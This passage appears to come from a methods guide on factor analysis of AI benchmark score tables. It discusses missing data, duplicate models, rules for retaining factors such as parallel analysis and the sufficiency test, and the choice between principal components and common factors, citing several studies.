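Public tables of benchmark scores are mostly empty. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but these filled only 7.6% of the cells. They then required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of cells filled. Requiring at least 16 scores per benchmark would have raised this to 47.6% but left only 53 benchmarks. Such thresholds remove the benchmarks that few developers report, which are often the ones needed to measure specialised abilities.

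**Complete cases.** The simplest method keeps only the models that have every score. Zhu did this and went from 421 configurations to 96. The loss is far worse in a public table, where the largest complete block that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found with ten benchmarks contained seven models. Keeping only complete cases also changes which models the analysis describes. When Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, a harder test of general knowledge, the number of complete models fell from 19 to 9. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 62%, and the coding benchmark's weight in it dropped from .45 to .20 (equal weights across six benchmarks would be .41). Krakauer suggests that the coding weight fell because models now use tools such as code interpreters for procedural work, but the loss of ten models could change the weights on its own.

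**Pairwise correlations.** An analyst can instead calculate each correlation from all models that have both scores. This uses more of the data, but each correlation may then describe a different set of models. Suppose two plain benchmarks in the invented suite are old and have scores for both old and new models, while the other five have scores only for new models. According to the first table in this section, the two old benchmarks could correlate .88 while the other plain benchmarks correlate .64. The two old benchmarks would then look almost exactly like the vision doublet, even though they share only the general factor.

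Pairwise correlations can also be inconsistent with each other. If one benchmark correlates .9 with each of two others, those two must correlate at least .62 in any single set of models. Correlations from different sets can fall below this minimum, and the table then implies a negative variance for some weighted sum of scores. Many programs then stop or alter the correlations until they are consistent.

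**Filling gaps from similar models.** A third method estimates each missing score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested a version that finds the models whose known scores are closest to the target model's and averages their scores on the missing benchmark. This is a reasonable way to predict a score, but it can erase what is specific to one test.

When a model has no score on the puzzle benchmark, the program picks its neighbours by their scores on the other six benchmarks, none of which involves puzzles. The neighbours therefore resemble the model in general ability but differ in puzzle skill. Averaging their puzzle scores cancels most of these differences, so the estimate is close to what general ability alone would predict. If the analyst fills half of the puzzle scores this way, and the averaging cancels the differences completely, the benchmark's uniqueness falls from .36 to .22 and its correlation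 with a plain benchmark rises from .64 to .71. The puzzle benchmark then looks like a better measure of general ability than it is, because half of its scores are predictions from general ability.

Filling gaps this way also weakens a doublet. If half of the scores on one vision benchmark are missing, the neighbours again match mainly on general ability, because only one of the six known scores involves vision. In the extreme case where the neighbours provide no information about vision, the correlation left for the vision factor falls from .25 to about .14.

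Low-rank completion has a similar weakness. It assumes that a few dimensions generate the whole table, estimates them from the known scores and uses them to fill the gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two dimensions because this predicted hidden scores best, with a median error of 4.6 points. But an ability that affects only three or four of 133 benchmarks hardly changes the median error, so a low error does not rule it out. Counting the dimensions of the completed table would be circular, since most of its cells come from a two-dimensional model. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) fills benchmark tables with the average prediction of a pretrained network. Like any method that enters a single best guess, this leaves out the variation around the guess.

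**Multiple imputation.** This method puts the variation back. The program predicts each missing score from the other benchmarks, adds random variation, and repeats the process to produce several complete tables. The analyst analyzes each table and combines the results. If the prediction for one vision benchmark uses the other, the filled scores can preserve the correlation between the two. The method cannot recover a singlet, though. The random variation restores the puzzle benchmark's uniqueness to the right size, but in the filled cells it is unrelated to how good each model is at puzzles.

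Goretzko (2021), in *Factor Retention in Exploratory Factor Analysis With Missing Data*, compared pairwise correlations with three kinds of multiple imputation on simulated data. The data sets had 250 to 1,000 cases, 16 to 48 tests, two to six factors and 10% or 25% of scores missing. One method for choosing the number of factors was parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. With a version of parallel analysis designed for common factors, pairwise correlations led to the right number in 98% of data sets, about as often as the best imputation methods.

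How the analyst combined the imputed tables mattered more. In the data sets with 250 cases, 48 tests and 25% of values missing, one imputation method led to the right number of factors only 33% of the time when Goretzko counted the factors in each table and took the most common answer. Averaging the correlations across the tables before counting raised this to 95%.

These results are encouraging only for larger and fuller tables than most AI suites have. Goretzko cites earlier work in which pairwise correlations did worse than multiple imputation, mainly with 60 or 120 cases. Every simulated factor had at least four tests on average, and none was minor. The gaps were either random or related to observed scores. But a developer may leave out a benchmark because its model did badly on it, and then the gap depends on the missing score itself. If models with weak vision have no vision scores,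 the remaining models differ less in vision and the vision factor shrinks. None of the four methods corrects this without further information about why scores are missing.

### Near-duplicate models and benchmarks

Leaderboards often list one AI model several times, at different settings of reasoning effort or as slightly modified copies. These rows are not independent cases. If a model happens to do unusually well on two unrelated benchmarks, listing it at five settings counts the coincidence five times, and the two benchmarks may start to look like a doublet. Duplicates also make the table seem larger than it is. Kearns's 4,395 models come from a leaderboard with only 64 distinct architectures. An earlier study of the same leaderboard, which Kearns describes, reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones.

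Removing duplicates can change the result considerably. When Zhu kept one row per base model, the complete table shrank only from 96 rows to 89, but the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Some of the structure beyond the first factor may have come from differences between settings of the same model. Such differences can be real, since extra reasoning time helps more on some benchmarks than on others, but an analyst should label a factor that reflects them as an effect of settings.

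Near-duplicate benchmarks are a bigger problem for minor factors, because two of them are enough to make a doublet. Suppose the invented suite gains a second version of the puzzle benchmark, with new questions in the same format. The two versions correlate .89, and the analysis now finds a puzzle factor. This result shows that puzzle scores are repeatable, which helps estimate reliability, but not that the ability extends beyond that format.

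Zhu's suite contains two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and two members of the τ-Bench family, which tests tool use in conversations. In an exploratory three-factor solution, the two Terminal-Bench versions loaded 1.01 and .82 on the factor that Zhu associates with realistic work. That factor may partly reflect what the two versions share. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model and one column per benchmark family, because otherwise the structure would reflect "measurement redundancy rather than shared capability". Their table does include composite indices, which should stay out of a factor analysis because an index correlates with its own components by construction.

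### Checklist before extracting factors

1. State whether the analysis is about progress over time or about differences among current models, and choose the release dates to match.
2. Keep one row per base model. Run the analysis again with all settings if the effect of reasoning effort is of interest.
3. Keep one column per benchmark family and drop composite indices. Set second versions aside for estimating reliability.
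4. Look at the distribution of scores on each benchmark. Do not count a benchmark towards an ability if nearly all models are at the ceiling, at zero or at the guessing rate.
5. For every pair of benchmarks, list how many models have both scores and when those models came out. Distrust any doublet whose pair covers a wider range of dates than the others.
6. Use complete cases if enough models remain. Otherwise use multiple imputation, include the other tests of the same ability in the predictions, and average the correlations before counting factors.
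7. Do not count or interpret factors in a table filled from similar models or by low-rank completion. Publish the share of filled scores for each benchmark.
8. Repeat the analysis with raw and logit scores, and with and without an adjustment for release date. Report a minor factor that appears in only some versions as dependent on that choice.
9. With fewer than about 50 distinct models, treat any minor factor as a hypothesis to test on new data.

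## Deciding how many dimensions to keep

Analysts have to specify how many factors the factor analysis software should extract, and most choose the number from eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component, in units of the variance of one standardised test, so a suite's eigenvalues add up to its number of tests. The usual rules keep the dimensions whose eigenvalues look too large to be due to chance. In a suite with a strong general factor, these rules often keep only one dimension, even if smaller factors exist.

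The invented suite has true eigenvalues of 4.91, .54, .36 (four times) and .11. The largest belongs to a weighted sum of all seven benchmarks, which mostly reflects general ability. The .54 belongs to a contrast between the two vision benchmarks and the other five, so the vision factor appears here. The four .36s come from differences among the five benchmarks without vision, and the .11 comes from the difference between the two vision benchmarks.

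### The eigenvalue-above-one rule

The simplest rule, often called the Kaiser criterion, keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a dimension should account for more variance than a single test does. Several statistics programs use this rule by default.

In small tables, the rule of keeping every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1 keeps too many. Even if no two tests truly correlate, about half of the eigenvalues in a sample exceed 1 by chance. In Krakauer's table of nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the rule would have kept a second factor. But in random tables of the same size, the second eigenvalue reached 1.92 one time in twenty, so 1.49 is within the range expected by chance.

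When factors correlate, the rule can keep too few. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, give the true eigenvalues for a suite with K factors and J tests for each. Every test loads a on its own factor, and every two factors correlate ρ. The second to Kth eigenvalues are then all equal to

1 + (J − 1)a² − Jρa²

This is the variance along a contrast that adds the tests of one factor and subtracts those of another. Each test contributes its own variance of 1, plus a² for each of the J − 1 other tests of its factor, minus ρa² for each of the J tests of the other factor.

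The eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if (J − 1)a² is greater than Jρa². The a² cancels, which leaves

J > 1 / (1 − ρ)

The loading has dropped out, so better tests do not help a factor pass the threshold. Only more tests or less correlated factors do:

| Correlation between factors | Tests needed per factor |
|---|---|
| .3 | 2 |
| .5 | 3 |
| .6 | 3 |
| .8 | 6 |
| .9 | 11 |

With two tests per category, each category's eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if the factors correlate less than .5, which is unlikely for AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's median correlation is .79 between benchmarks in the same category and .68 between benchmarks in different categories. If those medians held for every pair, the factors would correlate .86 (.68/.79), and each category would need eight benchmarks for its eigenvalue to exceed 1.

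A similar limit applies to a doublet alongside a general factor. In the invented suite, the general factor leaves a total variance of .72 unexplained across the two vision benchmarks. Even if the two benchmarks had no error and correlated perfectly, the second eigenvalue would be only .61. A doublet's eigenvalue can exceed 1 only if the general factor explains, on average, less than half of the variance of its two tests.

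### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with thresholds from random data:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real table and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Shuffle each benchmark's scores among the AI models, separately for each benchmark. This removes the real correlations but keeps the size of the table.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat the shuffling several hundred times.
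4. For each rank, use the mean or the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues as the threshold.
5. Keep the first dimension if its eigenvalue exceeds the first threshold, then compare the second, and stop at the first failure.

The comparison is sound for the first dimension, because the shuffled tables show what to expect if there are no common factors, but it is too strict for the second. A large first factor accounts for most of the variance in the real table, so the later eigenvalues have to be small. In the invented suite, the first eigenvalue leaves 2.09 for the other six, an average of .35. The shuffled tables have no such factor, and their second eigenvalue is above 1. Because the thresholds only fall toward 1 as more AI models are added, the vision factor's eigenvalue of .54 would fail no matter how many models were tested.

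Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call this effect shadowing and name the overall ability factor in educational testing as a typical cause. Their remedy, deflation, estimates the first factor's contribution, subtracts it from the data and looks for further factors in what is left. This lowers the threshold for each later factor, but accepting one factor can then lead to accepting another until the analysis keeps too many. They therefore also propose a stricter version that keeps a factor only if it improves the estimate of the underlying scores.

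Zhu's analysis of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks shows how high the thresholds can be. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, while the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. But the first eigenvalue left only 2.47 for the other 11 combined, so for the second to reach 1.57 would have required almost two thirds of that total.

Larger tables can give higher dimension counts. For the thousands of open models in Kearns's data, parallel analysis of the raw scores suggested five factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70% of the variance, yet three components exceeded the 95th percentile of random data. The number of columns may be part of the reason, because a dimension with 2% of the total variance has an eigenvalue of 0.2 in a table with ten columns and 2 in a table with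 100. Since the counts partly depend on the size of the table, they are not comparable across suites.

A less common version of parallel analysis uses common-factor eigenvalues, which leave out each test's unique variance. Its random thresholds fall toward 0 instead of 1 as the number of models grows, so with enough models the vision factor's eigenvalue of .35 would pass, but so would almost any other factor. *semanticfa* (2026) describes such an analysis of 874,434 responses to a personality questionnaire with a well-established five-factor structure. The analysis suggested ten factors, possibly because the sample was so large that even very small factors exceeded the thresholds.

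### The Empirical Kaiser Criterion

Braeken and van Assen's own rule takes account of the variance that earlier dimensions have used up. For p tests and n cases, the threshold for the jth eigenvalue is

(remaining variance / remaining dimensions) × (1 + √(p/n))²

or 1, whichever is larger. The remaining variance is p minus the first j − 1 eigenvalues, and the number of remaining dimensions is p − j + 1. The second term allows for sampling error.

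For Zhu's second eigenvalue, the formula without the minimum of 1 gives a threshold of (2.47 / 11) × 1.83 = .41. The observed value of .91 is more than twice that, although it still fails the full rule because it is below 1. Exceeding the lower threshold does not establish a second common factor. These eigenvalues include each test's uniqueness, so one benchmark that correlates weakly with all the others could also produce a large second eigenvalue.

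Braeken and van Assen keep the minimum of 1 partly to exclude factors based on only one or two tests. Without it, the rule would keep too many dimensions. In the invented suite with unlimited data, it would keep six, because the values of .36 are also above the average of what remains.

The criterion was designed for factors with at least three tests, and it works well for them. Braeken and van Assen simulated suites with three to five tests per factor. In the 499 conditions where their theory predicted success, the criterion found the right number of factors 97% of the time on average, compared with 83% for parallel analysis and 89% for the eigenvalue-above-one rule. In the other 221 conditions, the criterion was right only 18% of the time, and parallel analysis was right 7% of the time.

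### The Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test

Parallel analysis compares every eigenvalue with data that have no factors at all. The Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test, which Achim (2017), in *Testing the number of required dimensions in exploratory factor analysis*, developed from an earlier method by Green and colleagues, compares the second eigenvalue with data that have exactly one factor, the third with data that have exactly two, and so on:

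1. Start with k = 0 factors.
2. Fit a model with k factors to the real correlations, to obtain each test's loadings and uniqueness.
3. Simulate several hundred tables from this model, with the same numbers of cases and tests as the real one.
4. Find the eigenvalue at rank k + 1 in each simulated table.
5. If the real eigenvalue at that rank is above the 95th percentile of the simulated ones, k factors are not enough. Add one and return to step 2.
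6. Otherwise stop and keep k factors.

In the invented suite, the least-squares one-factor model has loadings of about .79 for the five benchmarks without vision and .86 for the two with it. If this model were true, the second eigenvalue would be .38. The actual value is .54, so with enough AI models the test rejects a single factor. The simulated tables also reproduce each benchmark's unique variance, so a benchmark that correlates weakly with the rest is not mistaken for a common factor.

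*GENSTRAT* (2026) applies the same logic to the strengths of 12 language models on 50 strategy games. The second factor accounted for 16% of the variance. About a fifth of the comparison tables with exactly one factor gave a share at least that large (p = .19), so there was no good reason to add a second factor. With only 12 models, however, a modest second factor could easily go undetected.

The older likelihood-ratio test also has the right starting point. It fits k factors by maximum likelihood and tests whether the model reproduces all the correlations to within sampling error. For the invented suite with 96 AI models, the test statistic for one factor would average about 60, against a critical value of 23.7, so the test would almost always show that one factor is not enough. This calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed and rows are independent, but near-duplicate models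 violate independence.

### How often the rules are right

Achim compared eight methods on simulated data with 3 or 6 factors, 4 or 8 tests per factor, loadings of .6 or .8, factor correlations of 0, .3 or .6, and 75, 150 or 300 cases. Achim then repeated these 72 conditions with one factor reduced to two tests, and generated 100 data sets for each of the 144 conditions.

The critical eigenvalue is the smallest true eigenvalue that a method has to keep in order to get the right number. Accuracy depended strongly on it:

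| Critical eigenvalue | Conditions | Parallel analysis | Likelihood-ratio test | Sufficiency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 18 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 53.1% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 54 | 36.2% | 26.9% | 76.6% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 24 | 74.0% | 41.5% | 90.0% |
| Above 2.0 | 48 | 95.3% | 87.7% | 96.3% |
| All | 144 | 57.7% | 48.1% | 82.5% |

The last column gives the version that Achim recommends. In the row where the critical eigenvalue was below 1, all four versions found the right number of factors 53% to 57% of the time, while parallel analysis did so in about seven of the 1,800 data sets. Every condition in that row had a doublet and factor correlations of .6.

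Given the correct number of factors, the recommended version of the sufficiency test added another in only 2.6% of data sets, fewer than the 5% its threshold allows, so its advantage did not come from adding factors too readily. But it still got the number wrong in almost half of the hardest cases, so a result of one factor does not rule out a doublet. AI suites may be harder still, because categories in Epoch AI's data correlated .68, while tests of different factors in Achim's simulations correlated .38 at most.

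The likelihood-ratio test did badly partly because of how Achim handled Heywood cases, in which a test's estimated uniqueness is zero or negative. He followed Karl Jöreskog's proposal to remove the test and count it as one extra factor, on the assumption that it measures some factor perfectly. If the test belongs to a doublet, removing it leaves its partner as a singlet, so the total should still be right. But when Achim reran the simulations with a doublet, this procedure was right only 17.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for stopping at a Heywood case and accepting the current number of factors. Without a doublet, both procedures were right 78% of the time.

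Later comparisons confirm that the sufficiency test is good, but they give little information about doublets. In *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, Caron (2025) simulated 24 tests with one to eight equally strong factors, loadings from .4 to .8, factor correlations up to .3, and 120, 240 or 480 cases. Each of the 360 scenarios had 1,000 data sets. The sufficiency test was the most accurate overall, and parallel analysis came second. Both methods and the Empirical Kaiser Criterion were close to 100% correct with one or two factors. The Empirical Kaiser Criterion was among the worst with six or eight factors, and Caron advises against it when small factors matter.

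Caron describes the hard scenarios as a test of small but meaningful factors, but every factor had at least three tests and correlations were .3 or less, so every true factor's eigenvalue is above 1 under Braeken and van Assen's formula. The factors were large enough for the rules to detect in principle, but sampling error made them hard to find. This may explain why parallel analysis did much better than in Achim's hardest conditions. With eight factors and loadings of .4, it even appeared to beat the sufficiency test.

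In the dissertation *Validierung und Weiterentwicklung neuer Methoden zur Bestimmung der Faktorenzahl in explorativen Faktorenanalysen*, Brandenburg (2022) found the two methods about equally accurate when each test measured one or two factors. The sufficiency test's advantage therefore depends on the data and is largest when factors are small or strongly correlated.

AI suites combine a general factor with small additional ones, and few simulations cover this pattern. Caron's June 2026 conference slides, *A comparison of dimensionality assessment methods in factor analysis*, list only one earlier comparison for models with a general factor and separate group factors, and none for models in which a general factor affects the tests through narrower ones.

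### One factor in 156 language models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep for 156 language models, and reported a single factor that explained 75% of the total variance. All ten benchmarks loaded strongly on it, from .77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, to .94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

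This is good evidence that the ten benchmarks share a great deal and that a single score captures most of the differences among those models, but not that the benchmarks share only one ability. The squared loadings add up to 7.5, which leaves 2.5 of the ten units of variance unexplained. Two of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, test work with tools over many steps, so they could form a doublet. Their loadings of .83 and .82 leave .30 and .33 of their variance unexplained. Even if they shared all of this variance and none of it was error, they could produce a second eigenvalue of only about .64. The two benchmarks with the most unexplained variance could produce one of about .74.

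The usual form of parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if the second eigenvalue is above 1, so it would have returned one factor whether or not the suite contained a doublet. The version that uses common-factor eigenvalues could in principle detect a doublet, but with 156 models the doublet would still have to be strong.

The result also doesn't cover abilities outside the ten benchmarks, none of which used images. In the same study, ten models took a visual version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion puzzle test. Their scores correlated .09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −.57 to .68, so this is only weak evidence that visual puzzle solving is a separate ability.

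Zhu's data show that a suite can contain more structure than parallel analysis keeps. Zhu predicted each of four benchmarks of realistic work from the other 11 benchmarks in the suite. A simple average of the 11 explained 77.1% of the variance in held-out scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. The factors also did better than the average on seven of the suite's eight other benchmarks. Zhu's explanation is that a small amount of extra information can improve a prediction without producing an eigenvalue above the random threshold. The factors did better only with linear prediction methods; the average did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The results also do not show how many factors there are, since any number from two to five did better than the average.

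### Whether to ignore minor factors

Many analysts would leave small factors out even if they could find them. Braeken and van Assen argue that a factor needs at least three tests to support a usable scale. They warn that extracting too many factors produces some that reflect superficial overlap, such as similar wording in two questions. A large enough sample will also make trivial factors statistically significant, which may explain the ten factors in the personality questionnaire.

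Kaiser also showed that a component has positive reliability, by a standard formula, only if its eigenvalue is above 1. But the formula measures how well the tests agree with each other, not whether scores would repeat, and it counts whatever the tests do not share as error. In the invented suite, suppose the analyst knows each model's general ability and subtracts it from the average of the two vision benchmarks. The remainder has a variance of .305, of which .25, or 82%, is real vision ability, so it measures that ability fairly reliably even though the vision factor's eigenvalue is .54.

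Achim replies that analysts may discard minor factors for simplicity, but should find them before deciding. A small eigenvalue can also come from two important abilities that correlate strongly. Suppose two abilities correlate .8 and each has four tests with loadings of .8. Each ability explains 64% of the variance in its tests, but the eigenvalue for the difference between them is only .87. An analyst using the eigenvalue-above-one rule would merge them and lose the distinction between models better at one ability and models better at the other.

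Achim's reply is more convincing on how many factors to keep. Braeken and van Assen's concerns apply more to interpreting and scoring the factors afterwards. A doublet in an AI suite may well reflect a shared answer format, but the analyst can't check this if the rule for choosing the number of factors cannot detect doublets.

### Recommended procedure

1. Before choosing a rule, work out whether it could find the factors of interest. For groups of equal size, divide the typical correlation within a group by the difference between the typical correlations within and between groups. Each group needs more benchmarks than this for its eigenvalue to exceed 1. For a doublet, add up the variance that the general factor leaves in the two benchmarks. If the total is below 1, the eigenvalue-above-one rule, the usual parallel analysis and the Empirical Kaiser Criterion will all miss it.
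2. Use parallel analysis only to decide whether there is at least one common factor.
3. Run the sufficiency test to decide whether there are more. The R function *nest* simulates 1,000 tables by default and has a setting for missing scores. It also accepts a correlation table, in which case enter the number of distinct base models as the sample size, not the number of rows.
4. Run the likelihood-ratio test as well. If a Heywood case appears, stop there, do not count it as an extra factor, and check whether the benchmark belongs to a doublet.
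5. Look at the correlations that remain after fitting the chosen number of factors. Caron points out that many different correlation tables have the same eigenvalues, so eigenvalues alone cannot show which tests belong together. In the invented suite, a one-factor model leaves a correlation of .16 between the two vision benchmarks and no more than about .03 between any other two.
6. If the methods disagree, or a dimension is borderline like Epoch AI's second component, report the range. "One factor by parallel analysis, two by the sufficiency test" is more informative than either number alone. Treat the additional factor as a candidate to check on new data.
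7. When reporting a single factor, state the number of models and benchmarks, and the smallest factor that the method could have found. Do not describe the result as the number of abilities that the models have, because the count leaves out every singlet.

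## Choosing between common factors and principal components

Principal component analysis keeps the specific variance that common factor analysis sets aside, so its components include abilities that only one test measures. However, they mix each such ability with the test's error, and the output doesn't separate the two.

### How the procedures work

Both methods start from the table of correlations, which has a 1 on the diagonal for each test. The 1 is the test's total variance. Component extraction uses the table as it stands:

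1. Find the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of weights with one weight per test. The first list gives the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance. Each later list gives the largest variance among sums that do not correlate with the earlier ones.
2. Keep as many components as the analysis needs.
3. Multiply each list by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the component loadings, which are the correlations between the tests and the component.

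Principal axis factoring, a common form of factor analysis, changes the diagonal first. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, give the steps:

1. Estimate each test's communality as the share of its variance that the other tests can predict.
2. Replace the 1s on the diagonal with these estimates.
3. Extract the chosen number of components from the altered table. Their loadings are the factor loadings.
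4. Recalculate each communality as the sum of the test's squared loadings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the communalities stop changing.

In the invented suite, the starting communalities are .58 for the five benchmarks without vision and .81 for the two with it. One pass raises them to .63 and .85, and they settle at the true values of .64 and .89. The table compares two factors with two components, after a rotation that sets the five other benchmarks' loadings on the vision dimension to zero:

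| | Two factors | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and puzzle benchmarks on the general dimension | .80 | .84 |
| Vision benchmarks on the general dimension | .80 | .76 |
| Vision benchmarks on the vision dimension | .50 | .61 |
| Share of total variance | 71% | 78% |

The factor loadings match the true ones, but for vision this is luck. The correlations of the two vision benchmarks are alike, so the procedure gives them equal loadings. It would report .50 for both no matter which pair of true loadings had produced those correlations.

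### Looking for a singlet among the components

Before rotation, the second component gives each vision benchmark a weight of .59 and each of the other five a weight of −.25. The puzzle benchmark is one of those five, so the component does not distinguish it from the four plain ones.

Later components do not help. The next four have equal eigenvalues, so a program can divide the differences among the five benchmarks without vision into components in any number of ways. It might print a component that contrasts the puzzle benchmark with the plain ones, but it could just as well print one that singles out a plain benchmark, whose leftover variance is all error. In a real sample, chance determines which components the program prints.

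A test does stand out if it measures general ability poorly. Suppose a suite has five tests that load .8 on the general factor and a sixth that loads .3. The second component then has an eigenvalue of .89 and is almost entirely the sixth test, with a weight of .98 on it and −.09 on each of the others. This component could be mistaken for a new ability. But the general factor leaves .91 of the sixth test's variance unexplained, and the component is the same whether that .91 is a rare skill or noise from a test with too few questions. Its eigenvalue is also larger than the vision component's .54, so one noisy test can look more important than a real ability that two tests measure.

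Factor analysis also shows that the sixth test is unusual, but it does so through a loading of .3 and a uniqueness of .91, compared with .36 for the other tests. With either method, the analyst needs an outside estimate of the test's reliability to find out whether it measures an ability.

### Why the methods disagree in sparse suites

Component loadings are too high when a dimension has few tests. Suppose J tests all load λ on a single factor, so that every two of them correlate λ². The first eigenvalue is then 1 + (J − 1)λ², and each test's loading on the first component is

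√(λ² + (1 − λ²) / J)

The second term is the test's uniqueness divided by the number of tests. de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, give the same formula for suites with several uncorrelated factors:

| True loading | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 1.00 | .74 | .63 | .52 | .43 |
| .5 | 1.00 | .79 | .71 | .63 | .57 |
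| .8 | 1.00 | .91 | .87 | .84 | .82 |

With one test, the principal component is the test itself, so the loading is 1 whatever the true value. With two tests, the component loadings are always equal, even if one test measures the ability much better than the other. These loadings look precise, but they follow from the method's assumptions, because one or two tests are not enough to determine the true values. Adding benchmarks for other abilities does not help, because the gap between component and factor loadings depends on the number of tests per factor and not on the size of the suite, as Widaman (1993) showed in *Common Factor Analysis Versus Principal Component Analysis*.

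Components also make related abilities look more separate than they are. De Winter and Dodou report Widaman's example of two factors that correlate .5, each with test loadings of .8, .6 and .4. The corresponding components correlated only .32, and their loadings were .77, .77 and .71, so the weakest test looked almost as good as the best. In another study they describe, components tended to merge a weak factor into stronger ones, while factor analysis recovered it better.

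Findings that the choice hardly matters do not carry over to suites with one or two tests per ability, because the formula predicts close agreement when each factor has many strong tests. The intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen often ran both methods on the same data and saw practically no difference. De Winter and Dodou also describe simulations in which the two gave nearly the same results, but critics pointed out that one such study used 36 variables.

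Principal components can account for more variance than common factors even when each factor has several items. In *Best Practices in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Costello and Osborne (2005) analysed 24,599 students' answers to 13 items about how they see themselves, with four or five items per factor. Three components accounted for 68.0% of the variance and three factors for 59.4%. The sample was far too large for chance to explain the difference, which comes from the items' unique variance.

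Components have practical advantages. De Winter and Dodou report that defenders of components argue that they never produce Heywood cases and that the data determine each model's component scores exactly, whereas factor scores are estimates. In de Winter and Dodou's own simulations, component loadings were also more stable than factor loadings, but they matched the true loadings less closely when tests differed in how strongly they loaded on a factor or when the analyst kept the wrong number of dimensions. Stability alone is a poor reason to choose components, since a component computed from a single test always has a loading of 1, which is perfectly stable but gives no information about the test.

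### Eight skills from 44 tasks

Maimon and colleagues chose common factors over principal components because a component can reflect the peculiarities of one task. They ran 60 language models on 44 tasks, averaged each score over three prompts, and extracted eight factors by principal axis factoring. They then applied varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated and favours a few large loadings on each. To name the factors, they used two language models to generate suggestions from the tasks with the highest loadings, then edited the results.

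| Factor | Strongest loadings | Listed tasks with .50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | QQP .86, MRPC .85, WNLI .83 | 9 |
| Entailment and bias | QNLI .92, RTE .89, BBQ .73 | 5 |
| Long-document comprehension | CoQA .88, XSum .86, SQuAD .85 | 8 |
| Truthful instruction following | TruthfulQA .77, bAbI .58, M3Exam .33 | 2 |
| Domain knowledge | BoolQ .84, MedQA .80, OpenBookQA .68 | 4 |
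| Social and ethical judgment | none above .38 | 0 |
| Precision and fidelity | SQuALity .78, Math .49, QuALITY .41 | 1 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA .68, Synthetic Reasoning .42, TriviaQA .42 | 1 |

Costello and Osborne call a factor weak and unstable if it has fewer than three items, and solid if it has five or more items with loadings of at least .50. By that standard, three of the eight factors are solid and domain knowledge comes close. The instruction-following factor is nearly a doublet.

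The last two factors in the table each depend heavily on one task. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accounts for 43% of the variance that the reasoning factor explains in its five listed tasks. SQuALity, which grades summaries of long documents, accounts for 48% of the corresponding variance for the precision factor. The other tasks are only weakly linked. For example, the reasoning factor adds only .17 to the correlation between TriviaQA and a legal task (.42 × .40), while in a table of 60 models, correlations between unrelated tasks typically differ from zero by about .13 by chance. Another reason for doubt is that Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model, has one of the two highest scores on graduate-level reasoning. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to training on scientific text, but a factor that reflects quirks of a few tasks could produce the same ranking.

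**Reliability.** Maimon and colleagues take the tasks with the highest loadings on each factor, at least four per factor, and measure how well they agree. Cronbach's alpha, the better known of their two measures, depends on the number of tasks k and their average correlation r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

They report an alpha of .836 and a McDonald's omega, which allows for unequal loadings, of .821. They conclude that the tasks within each factor are consistent, but give only this one pair of figures for eight factors. For the precision factor, the four highest loadings imply an average correlation of .26 and an alpha of .58. For the reasoning factor, the alpha is .54. Scores on the tasks may correlate more strongly than this because the tasks share other factors. GSM8K, for example, loads .39 on precision and .46 on domain knowledge. Correlation due to other factors raises alpha without making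 the tasks a better measure of precision.

With eight factors, no task has a uniqueness above .38. Maimon and colleagues take this as a sign of good coverage, but a spurious factor also lowers a task's uniqueness.

Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors based on the eigenvalue-above-one rule and a target of 85% of the variance. They plot the cumulative variance but do not list the eigenvalues, so readers cannot check the rule directly. The rule is also very lenient for a table with 60 rows and 44 columns, where the largest eigenvalue of purely random data is above 3. In Costello and Osborne's samples, it kept too many factors 36% of the time. Reaching the 85% target shows how well the factors compress the table, but is little evidence that each one is shared by several tasks.

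Maimon and colleagues also had only 1.4 models per task. When Costello and Osborne drew samples with two students per item, only 10% of the analyses recovered the correct structure, compared with 70% at 20 students per item. Maimon and colleagues' tasks have higher communalities than the questionnaire items, which reduces the number of cases needed, but probably not enough for factors with a single strong task.

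**Stability.** Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis with changes and measured how far the factors turned. An angle of 0° means that a factor stayed the same, and 90° that nothing of it remained. They count angles up to about 25° as strong similarity:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Six or seven factors instead of eight | More than 43° for the least important factors |
| Nine or ten factors | At most 26° for the original factors |
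| 30% of models left out, five times | Less than 14° |
| One task left out at a time | At most 2.4° |

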